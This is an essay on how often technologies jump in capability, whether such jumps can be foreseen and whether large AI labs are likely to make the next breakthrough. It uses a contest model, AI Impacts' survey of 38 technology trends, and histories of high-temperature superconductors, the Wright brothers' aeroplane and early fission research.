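# Sudden breakthroughs in AI and other technologies: how often they happen, whether they can be foreseen, and who makes them

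## What a breakthrough is, and what "most likely to make it" means

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on examples and adjusting the parameters slightly to improve its output. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict a huge body of text. Later stages of training teach them to follow instructions and solve problems. All of this takes computing power, called compute, much of which comes from GPUs, chips originally designed for video game graphics. A developer who wants a better model can put more compute and data into the same method, which is called scaling, or look for a better method.

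A common view is that AI improves in small steps for years until one new idea changes the field, and that one of the biggest companies will have that idea. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed the first half of this view in December 2025. According to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he said that innovation goes on all the time, even within scaling, but guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo humans, would still need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He had in mind breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models use, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

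Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar bet in March 2026. Gary Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman as expecting another new architecture, as big a gain as the transformer was over the design it displaced. Marcus, who has argued against scaling for years, treats the remark as a concession. That seems too strong, since someone can bet that a better design exists and still expect large gains from the current one. Hassabis's emphasis has changed over time. In AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond* (2024), Hassabis expected a gradual process rather than a step. By May 2026, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis forecast AGI around 2030, possibly 2029, out of growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path.

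The common view contains four separate claims:

1. Most progress in AI is incremental, meaning that it consists of many small steps along an established approach.
2. Now and then a breakthrough, a single new idea, opens a line of progress that the earlier methods could not have reached.
3. Nobody can forecast these ideas.
4. The largest labs, the few companies with the most computing power and research staff (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), will have them.

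People accept some of these claims and reject others. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was going back to research, only with big computers. He accepts something like claims 1 and 2 but doubts claim 4. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes an older scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Anyone who expects that believes the opposite of claim 4. One can also doubt that AI needs another breakthrough. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 Transformer article about people who left the leading companies to try something else, concedes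 that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Claim 3 is vague. Hassabis and Altman both forecast that a breakthrough would come, but neither said what it would be, which is harder to predict and more useful to know. The field's record on predicting what a breakthrough will be is poor but not hopeless. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a January 2026 exchange between Burry, Clark and colleagues, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalled that in 2017 most people were betting on agents that start blank and learn from a series of ever harder tasks, as in the big labs' game-playing projects. Those projects produced superhuman players of particular games, but general systems came from pretraining on large datasets. Clark says that "a few people correctly bet" on pretraining. He is speaking with hindsight, and his company benefited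 from that bet, so those few people may have seemed less prescient at the time.

### Kuhn's revolutions, from far away and up close

Claims 1 and 2 together resemble an account of science that Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, published in 1962 as *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn argued that most researchers in a mature science work within a paradigm, a set of shared methods and assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the paradigm supplies both the puzzles and the tools for solving them. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving normal science. Nye, in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views*, quotes his remark that hardly any research, even by the greatest scientists, sets out to be revolutionary. But such detailed work keeps turning up anomalies, results that do not fit the paradigm. If the best researchers fail for long enough to deal with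 them, the field loses confidence in the paradigm and enters a crisis, in which people take rival approaches seriously. A revolution occurs when one rival wins over the leading researchers and becomes the new paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn held that intensely detailed normal science was the fastest way to a revolution, but admitted that he had no idea how scientists in a crisis come up with their brilliant new ideas.

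Few specialists now accept this account in detail. One objection that bears directly on AI is that revolutions tend to look like a series of small steps when historians examine them closely. For example, Max Planck derived a formula for the radiation of hot bodies in 1900, and over the next two and a half decades Planck and (mainly) other people turned the derivation into a pillar of quantum theory. Yet in a 1978 book, Kuhn found little ground for calling Planck a revolutionary in 1900, and moved the start of the quantum revolution to Einstein and Ehrenfest in 1905. An older version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield, who wrote in 1961, when discussing Copernicus, that thorough-going revolutions in science are "just about out of the question". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* recounts that Kuhn,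 too, adopted an evolutionary picture late in life and compared revolutions to one species splitting into two, an event that nobody can date exactly even afterwards.

The philosopher Brad Wray replies that a revolution need not be abrupt so long as the change is thorough. On this view, a gradual change can still be a breakthrough, but calling it one is a judgement about its consequences, which people can only make years later. Lists of famous breakthroughs are then biased, and so is any count of who makes them, because the lists attach one name and one date to what may have been a long chain of work by many groups. The name may well belong to whoever made that work visible.

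### Three things people call a jump

People disagree about sudden progress partly because they use "breakthrough" for different events. It can mean a new idea. It can also mean a discontinuity, a break in a measured trend, whose size researchers can express as how many years ahead of the trend a result arrived. Or it can mean a sudden effect on society, when millions of people adopt a technology within months.

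A new idea and a break in a trend need not happen together. Patel notes in *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the mathematician, that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred model. A graph of the accuracy of astronomical predictions over the centuries would therefore show this major scientific idea as a small step backwards. Conversely, a company that spends ten times as much as anyone before it may break a trend without a new idea.

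Sudden social effects are a particularly bad guide to when an idea arose. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares ChatGPT with the World Wide Web, which went from obscure technical standard to household name very quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many of them with modems, and the telephone network already reached everywhere. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, vast amounts of text were already in digital form, and most office work had already moved onto computers. ChatGPT surprised the public, but researchers could see that it was built on published work. The idea behind it, the transformer, had come from Google five years earlier.

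### The favourite and the field

Claim 4 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the largest lab is more likely to make the next breakthrough than any other single lab, or that the largest lab will probably make it, which requires it to be more likely to do so than all its rivals combined. The first can be true when the second is false, just as the favourite in a race with many runners is more likely to win than any other runner but usually loses.

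An imaginary field makes the difference plain. One lab has 25% of all the resources for AI research, three more have 15% each, and sixty small groups have 0.5% each. Let a group's chance of having the idea first be proportional to its share of resources, *s*, raised to a power *r*:

chance of group *i* = *s*ᵢʳ ÷ (the sum of *s*ʳ over all 64 groups)

| Power *r* | Largest lab | Four big labs together | Sixty small groups together |
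|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 28% | 72% |
| 1 | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 93% | 7% |

In every row, the largest lab is the most likely single source of the breakthrough, but its chance is below 50%. In this field, the power has to be about 2.2 for the largest lab to reach 50%, while the four big labs together pass 50% at roughly 0.76. So "the largest labs will have it" can easily be true when "the largest lab will have it" is false, and people who argue about claim 4 often start with the first claim and end up making the second.

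The power *r* measures the returns to size, or how fast a group's chance of a breakthrough grows with its resources. Doubling a group's resources multiplies its odds against any given rival by 2ʳ, which is 1.4 when *r* is 0.5, 2 when *r* is 1 and 2.8 when *r* is 1.5. When *r* is 0, all 64 groups have the same chance, whatever their resources. As *r* grows without limit, the biggest spender's chance of winning approaches 100%.

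Economists call this formula the Tullock contest success function and use it to study lobbying and conflict, among other things. In its simplest version, with a power of 1, the chance of winning is proportional to effort; *Success in contests* contrasts this with the all-pay auction, in which the greatest effort wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the justifications for contest functions into four types and find that the Tullock form follows from all four. One of them, the stochastic type, is easy to picture in research. If each group finds the idea at random, at its own constant rate and independently of the others, then its chance of being first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Setting the rate at *s*ʳ gives the formula above. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, works out axioms for contests in which some competitors start ahead, as a lab with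 years of unpublished results probably does.

None of this shows what the power is in AI, and the people best placed to know disagree. Hassabis argued in an interview published by CMSWire that having many strong researchers lets Google push existing methods and pursue entirely new architectures at the same time, both with maximum force. On the 20VC podcast in April 2026 (transcript on Versolexis), he added that labs able to invent new algorithmic ideas would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years, and that Google's groups had made about 90% of the breakthroughs underlying the modern industry. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) finds that claim broadly consistent with the academic record, but calls the figure a matter of interpretation and as much positioning as history. Even if the figure is right, the power also depends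 on Google's share of the resources. Making 90% of the breakthroughs with 90% of the resources would mean a power of about 1, while making them with 30% would suggest either a much higher power or better researchers.

Sutskever's argument supports a low power. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, was built on two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Sutskever told Patel that research needs some compute, but that it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount anyone has. Patel reasonably objected that the transformer became what it is because people kept confirming it at larger and larger scale, and asked how a smaller lab with fifty ideas would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute to prove its ideas, though as the head of a smaller lab he has an interest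 in saying so. He grants that more compute helps in building the very best system and becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm.

That concession suggests two powers, a lower one for having an idea and a higher one for exploiting it. Google's decision to merge its two AI groups in 2023 fits the higher one. Hassabis explained that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects (Fortune, 2026). In the imaginary field, a merger between two of the 15% labs raises their joint chance from 36% to 45% when the power is 1.5, leaves it unchanged when the power is 1, and cuts it from 13% to about 10% when the power is 0.5. Pooling everything therefore makes sense for a company that wants the best model next year, but it may be the wrong choice if the goal is to find an idea as important as the transformer.

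The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the groups' tries as independent. Sutskever complained that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", until everyone was doing the same thing and there were more companies than ideas. Suppose, at a power of 1, that the three 15% labs only repeat the leader's experiments. They then add nothing to the chance of a discovery, and the four big labs' combined chance falls from 70% to about 45%. Small groups crowd together as well. A preprint on 7.2 million computer-science papers, described in *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026), suggests that breakthroughs themselves pull researchers towards the winning approach. Crowding matters less if the next idea is similar to what the big labs already do, because several of them will probably reach it within months of each other and it will hardly matter which was first. If the idea is very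 different, their combined share of the world's compute overstates their chance of finding it, perhaps by a lot.

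## A survey of 38 technology trends: how often progress jumps

Counting jumps in past technologies can test part of the common view. If progress mostly comes in small steps, with a rare leap when someone has a new idea, the records should show long smooth stretches and a few large breaks. From 2015 to 2021, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for such breaks. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), mainly the work of Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. The team wanted to know how often jumps happen in technology generally (the base rate), as a starting point for judging how likely one is in AI.

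The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched the web for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes and, as Discover magazine reported, offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. For each case, they looked for a quantity with records over many years, such as the pounds of cotton that one worker could clean in a day. Many suggestions dropped out because nobody could find data. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, around fifty remained unexamined or unfinished.

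### Turning a record into years

The record temperature for superconductors is a good example of the measurement. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance when it is colder than its critical temperature. This temperature is given in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start from absolute zero. Mercury, the first known superconductor, set the record at 4.2 K in 1911. The record rose to 23.2 K by 1973, 35 K in 1986 and 93 K in 1987.

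AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it came:

years early = (new record − old record) ÷ past gain per year − years since the old record

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the average gain before the 1987 record as 0.41 K a year, based on a rise from 4.2 K to 35 K over 75 years. At that rate, the next 58 K would have taken about 141 years. They took one, so the record came about 140 years early. The same calculation gives a much smaller jump for 1986. The record had risen by about 0.31 K a year up to 1973, so the step from 23.2 K to 35 K represented about 38.5 years of progress. It came 13 years after the previous record, and AI Impacts scored it as 26 years early. Because the method subtracts the time since the previous record, a field that stalls for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in a single step scores zero.

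The researchers called a jump moderate if it came at least ten years earlier than the past trend predicted, and large if it came at least a hundred years earlier. They assumed that each trend was a straight line or grew by a constant percentage unless the data clearly fit neither, and they updated their estimate of the trend with each new record. When progress seemed to have sped up for good, they started a new trend at the third fast point.

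A jump also had to depart clearly from a well-established trend to count as robust, which was a matter of judgement. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser was a robust jump in building height, after seven thousand years in which the tallest structures had grown from five metres to thirteen. The even taller pyramid at Meidum, built soon afterwards, was also a large jump by the formula, but Grace did not count it as robust because the trend was unclear after Djoser.

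### Ten events

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, which came from 63 separate events. Thirty-nine of the jumps were large, but most of those occurred in sparse or ragged data, and only 14 were robust. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can cause jumps in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes each of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years early |
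|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across | 351 |
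| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across | about 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. Twenty-six of the 38 trends had none, and in the other twelve the average share was 38%. So even in trends that people had picked because they looked jumpy, about 86% of the progress came in other ways. That 86% includes moderate jumps and jumps that Grace could not tell from noise, as well as small steps, but the result still supports the claim that most progress is incremental.

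The list is weaker evidence that new ideas cause the jumps. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. It lost money for years and never filled its holds with cargo. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, fired about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had wanted one. Some famous new ideas, meanwhile, produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

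People could have foreseen at least one of the ten events. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it must start at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and anyone who watched both trends could have predicted that the crossing record would leap as soon as a rocket had the range. The 1919 flight also shows how gradual progress in one quantity can cause a sudden jump in another. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping.

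Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change came with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

### Features and overall performance

Most of the jumps occurred in one kind of metric. AI Impacts distinguished features, which are good to have but aren't a technology's main purpose, from measures that come close to that purpose.

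| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps over ten years | Jumps per trend | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature, such as critical temperature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

One likely reason is that a builder can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was much faster than a ship for a message of 140 characters, but slower for one of more than about 1,400 words.

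Overall performance, by contrast, depends on many parts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that when progress depends on many subproblems, a jump in one of them will often have little effect on the total. If a job has ten stages that each take an hour, and an invention makes one of them instant, the job still takes nine hours.

Limits in the data may also explain part of the contrast. The survey covered only six trends in product performance. It had only three measures of overall value, which takes costs into account. None of the three jumped, but Grace notes that they were especially hard to measure, so the team may have missed some jumps. People may also notice sudden changes in a ship's size more easily than in its usefulness, which would skew the examples they suggest. I expect the pattern would hold with better data, though the difference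 may not be as large as 4.6 jumps against 0.3.

### How far the count depends on choices

The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. However, the team examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest, which would make the frequencies too low.

The choice of curve matters at least as much. The Royal Navy's largest warships show 17 moderate jumps in two measures of size if the expected trend is steady growth, but none if it is a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* is only 11 or 13 years early on the same hyperbola, instead of about 400. The superconductor result also depends on the curve. From 1911 to 1986 the record grew by an average of about 2.8% a year, and if that percentage is the trend, the leap to 93 K was only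 about 34 years early, too small for the list of ten. A straight line fits the earlier records reasonably well, so AI Impacts' choice is defensible, but the figure of 140 years does not deserve much weight.

Sparse data also make some scores unreliable. Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin of 1793 scores 10 to 25 years, while two obscure earlier machines score over a thousand years each, quite possibly because records of the machines before them are missing. Grace expected further research to correct many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

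Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had no obvious reason to favour sudden ones. Sempere read about each technology and judged whether its progress had jumped. Nineteen seemed to have jumped, thirteen might have and eighteen probably had not. Sempere called twelve of the jumps big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. The lower estimate, 8%, assumes that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for large and robust jumps.

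A member of the AI Impacts team compared the eight technologies that both studies covered. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. If the same share of Sempere's twelve were confirmed, about five technologies in fifty would have a large robust jump. That is 10%, close to the lower estimate. The team member also pointed out that Sempere's list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms. A jump can happen in more places in a broad field, so the rate for any single line of work should be lower.

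Another critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival research almost any development looks continuous on some graph, even though progress in European ships did not look continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that jumps missed in this way would only make the true rate higher. The critic has a point about effects on society, but how a technology looks to outsiders is weak evidence of how its inventors developed it.

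Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on a random sample of trends, although Grace listed that as an open question in 2020. Google DeepMind still used Grace's work for its base rate in 2025, when it argued that large jumps are rare in areas that people have already worked hard to optimise. It made an exception for a paradigm shift big enough to replace the old subproblems with new ones. This exception is large because people who expect a breakthrough in AI often have such a shift in mind.

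### Two people in Zurich, then a crowd

The survey's totals do not show who made the jumps or what they spent. For superconductors, the people involved have described both. Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), in *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, recall that before 1986 physicists generally looked for higher temperatures by one of two routes. One was a rule of thumb about the number of outer electrons per atom, which had led to the best alloys. The other was the BCS theory of 1957, named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, which gives the critical temperature as

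*T* = 1.14 Θ × exp(−1 ÷ *NV*)

Here Θ rises with the frequency at which the crystal can vibrate, *N* is the density of available electron states, and *V* is the strength of the attraction that the vibrations create between electrons. Raising any of the three should raise the transition temperature, but hard crystals with a high Θ tend to have a small *V*, and a higher *N* or *V* can make the crystal unstable. Many physicists thought the limit was about 30 K.

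Oxides, compounds that contain oxygen, seemed unlikely superconductors because most of them are insulators. A few did superconduct, and two reached 13 K in the 1970s, but attempts to improve on one of these failed when the material stopped behaving like a metal. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller knew oxides well, and their laboratory, IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, had studied them for over twenty years. Bednorz and Müller (1987), in *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, explain that certain metal ions, including copper, distort the crystal around them. An electron may then drag the distortion along as it moves, and Bednorz and Müller hoped that this strong link between electrons and crystal would give a high critical temperature.

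They started in 1983 and, according to the University of Zurich, kept the work confidential as a "submarine project". Two years of experiments, mostly with nickel compounds, produced no superconductor. For much of that time Bednorz had to use another group's measuring equipment late in the evening. In late 1985 he read an article by French chemists who were interested in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper as a catalyst. He made a series of similar samples within a day, but didn't measure them until after a visit by IBM's director of research and a long holiday. In January 1986 the resistance of one sample suddenly fell at 11 K, and within two weeks the pair had raised the start of the drop to 35 K. They were also lucky that their chemical process failed to reproduce the French compound, which does not superconduct, and instead made a mixture containing one that does.

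This breakthrough came from a very large company, but the project itself consisted of two people with borrowed equipment. IBM's main contribution was probably to let a respected scientist pursue an unlikely idea for more than two years, although it also paid for better instruments as the work went on. The laboratory may have been unusually good at supporting such work. Europhysics News (1988) reported that the 1987 Nobel Prize for Bednorz and Müller made it the first laboratory with winners in two successive years.

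Few people paid attention at first, because there had been many false alarms about warm superconductors and the first paper had a cautious title and no magnetic measurements. But groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing had never given up on oxides and saw the paper's importance at once. Ching-Wu Chu, who led the Houston group, writes in *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* (2017) that federal funding for the field had by then "diminished to a trickle".

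Chu read the paper in November 1986 and reproduced the result within weeks. Under pressure, the critical temperature of the Houston samples rose to 52 K, which suggested to Chu that smaller atoms might have the same effect by squeezing the crystal from within.

Chu recruited a former student, Maw-Kuen Wu, who ran a group at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. On 12 January 1987 a sample in Houston showed signs of superconductivity up to about 96 K, but the signal had vanished by the next day. On 29 January Wu's group, which had replaced lanthanum with the smaller yttrium, saw a drop in resistance above 77 K. Wu took the sample to Houston the following day, and the two groups confirmed stable superconductivity at about 93 K. This mattered in practice because liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, is a much cheaper coolant than liquid helium.

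The new idea and the big jump therefore came from different people. Bednorz and Müller started the line of research, but their record was only 26 years early, and Grace did not count it as robust. The jump of 140 years came from two university groups who took up the published idea. Nobody outside Zurich had predicted the idea, but once it was public, someone with the right experiments could foresee much of what would follow. In December 1986 Chu told Müller that he was confident of reaching 77 K, though Müller privately thought this over-optimistic.

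Credit for the yttrium compound is harder to assign. Chu had included its recipe in a patent application on 12 January, but attempts in Houston to make the compound failed. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *UAHuntsville student recounts discovery of first high temperature superconductor* (2012) credits the formula to Jim Ashburn, then a first-year physics graduate student. A letter in The Scientist complained that the media had wrongly credited Chu with the discovery, and the American Physical Society later corrected an article by Daniel Garisto that had named the wrong team.

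Any lead was short, because dozens of groups repeated the yttrium experiments and isolated the compound within days. By the end of 1987 a physicist at an industrial laboratory was telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the field had put more hours into these copper oxides in one year than into all earlier superconductors in 75, so researchers should already have found any that superconducted much above 90 K. In January 1988 a Japanese group announced a copper oxide containing bismuth that superconducted at 105 K. Two other groups had reported a related bismuth compound the previous summer, but it superconducted at only 8 K, and in the rush for higher records nobody followed it up. Chu had written "exciting, more study needed!" on the preprints but then did nothing, which he and his colleagues think delayed the discovery by at least half a year.

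Progress then slowed, at least for materials at ordinary pressure. The record reached about 134 K in 1993 and stayed there until March 2026, when *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reported 151 K from Chu's laboratory in Houston. The gain of 17 K in 33 years averages about 0.5 K a year, which is roughly twice the average pace before Bednorz and Müller but far below the pace of about 14 K a year between 1986 and 1993.

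## The aeroplane and the atomic bomb: failed forecasts, small discoverers and large budgets

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, spent less than $1,000 in cash on the experiments that led to the first aeroplane flights in December 1903. The United States spent about $2 billion on the first atomic bombs. But the bomb also started with a few people and cheap equipment, as the copper oxide superconductors did half a century later. Nearly all the money was spent on turning the idea into a weapon. Both inventions are standard evidence for claim 3, that nobody can forecast a breakthrough, because some of the people who made them had recently thought success unlikely or a lifetime away.

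### Two launches and a thousand glides

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, was the favourite in the race to fly. In 1896 his unmanned, steam-powered models flew as far as 4,200 feet. Two years later he obtained $50,000 from the War Department to build a machine that could carry a man, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*. By late 1900 his staff included a chief engineer, seven machinists and three carpenters, according to Financial History (2017). When the government money ran out, he drew on private gifts to the Smithsonian, including one from Alexander Graham Bell.

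Langley's Great Aerodrome had a 52-horsepower engine, but its controls were so primitive that its pilot, Charles Manly, would have had little control over it. A catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac River launched it, so the untested frame took the greatest strain at take-off. On 7 October 1903 the aircraft fell straight into the river. On 8 December its rear wings began to fold before it had left the launching rail. Major Macomb, who observed the project for the army, reported that a practical machine would probably take experts years more work. Financial History reports that the War Department refused to pay for any more. The Wright brothers flew nine days after the second crash.

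The Wrights had paid for everything themselves. Their authorised biographer, Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, reports Orville's recollection that they spent less than $1,000 in cash, including train fares, and estimates that the total would still have been under $2,000 with a fair wage for their labour. Langley's government grant alone was more than 25 times as large. Other big spenders also failed. The Wrights recall in *The Early History of the Airplane* that Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000 and that Clément Ader's machine, which the French government paid for, failed. But many experimenters with small budgets failed too, and two of the best, Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, were killed flying their gliders. Since there were many small projects and only a few large ones, one small project's success is weak evidence about whether larger projects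 do better.

Langley lost to the Wrights despite having a more powerful engine. Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodome* gives his machine's weight with a pilot as 750 pounds, about the same as theirs, and his engine was more than three times as powerful. The Wrights thought it wasteful to mount costly machinery on wings that nobody knew how to manage, so they set out to learn to glide first.

Earlier glider pilots had balanced by shifting their bodies. That could not work for large machines, because the disturbing forces grew with the area of the wings while the pilot's weight stayed the same. Other designers set the wings in a shallow V so that the machine would right itself, but this made it rock in gusty air. The Wrights deliberately built a machine that would not right itself, and gave the pilot controls to balance it.

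An aircraft can pitch (its nose rises or falls), roll (one wing drops) and yaw (its nose swings sideways). A horizontal rudder at the front of the brothers' glider controlled pitch. To control roll, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and gained lift. This worked when the brothers flew the glider as a kite. In free flight, the steeper wing sometimes sank, because its extra drag slowed it until it lost more lift than the angle had added. A fixed vertical tail made this problem worse. The brothers eventually solved it with a movable rear rudder that worked together with the wing twisting to control yaw.

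The glider of 1901 also produced only about a third of the lift that the brothers had calculated. The standard formula was

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

where *S* is the area of the wings, *V* is the speed of the air, *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for the pressure of air. Most people took *k* to be 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), but the Wrights worked out from their own flights that it was about 0.0033. They also distrusted the published values of *C*, so they built a wind tunnel and tested model wings from September to December 1901. They tabulated nearly 50 shapes at intervals of 2.5 degrees from 0 to 45 degrees, which makes roughly 900 readings. According to NASA, this gave them the most detailed data in the world for designing wings.

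The brothers also used the same data to design their propellers, which they treated as wings travelling along a spiral. Their first pair turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. This partly made up for their weak engine.

All this depended on cheap tests. The Wrights made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902, whereas Langley launched his full-sized machine only twice in total. Their tests were cheap partly because they chose to use gliders, which Langley could have built too. Langley did help them indirectly, though. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, the historian Tom Crouch explains that Langley's reputation and model flights had persuaded the Wrights that an aeroplane was possible.

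### The small step at Kitty Hawk

| Year | Machine | Longest flight | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Glider | 389 feet | Exposed the errors in the published data |
| 1902 | Glider | over 600 feet | Wings from the tunnel data, movable rear rudder |
| 1903 | Powered | 852 feet | Engine and propellers |
| 1904 | Powered | about 2¾ miles | First full circle |
| 1905 | Powered | 24 miles | Dependable control in turns |

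The famous step from 1902 to 1903 less than doubled the length of the best flight, and the next two years multiplied it by about 150. The comparison is rough, because a glider travels downhill and the best flight of 1903 was into a 20-mile-an-hour wind. Still, the aeroplane of 1903 was barely usable. The Wrights admit that they had not entirely solved the problem of balance in 1904, when the machine would sometimes roll over in a turn whatever the pilot did. *The Wright Story*, by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, calls the 1902 glider the first fully controllable aircraft, so one could reasonably date the invention to 1902, 1903 or 1905.

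Speed records do not settle the date either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one record between 1903 and 1976 that was more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set it in 1956, 19 years early. The series begins in 1903, so it cannot show a jump in that year. The first aeroplanes were slower than the fastest trains, and aeroplanes broke no existing trend until they could do something useful, such as cross the Atlantic in 1919.

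So the Wrights made their breakthrough almost entirely by incremental progress. Their one new idea, if there was one, was that the pilot should actively balance the machine about all three axes. A better engine would not have led Langley to that idea. But the Wrights also needed correct figures for lift, and two more years of practice after Kitty Hawk, before they had a practical aeroplane.

### Fission, foreseen and overlooked

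The idea for the atomic bomb came before anyone knew of a material that would make it work. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he thought of a way to get power from atoms soon afterwards, while crossing a London street.

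A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Suppose that some element releases two neutrons whenever one neutron splits its nucleus. Those two can split two more nuclei, which release four neutrons, and so on. If *k* now stands for the average number of new splits that each split causes, then

splits in generation *n* = *k*ⁿ

The reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. With *k* equal to 2, about 80 generations are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. A smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a large lump than from a small one, so there is a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can keep the reaction going. Szilard described the chain reaction and critical mass in patent applications in 1934, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

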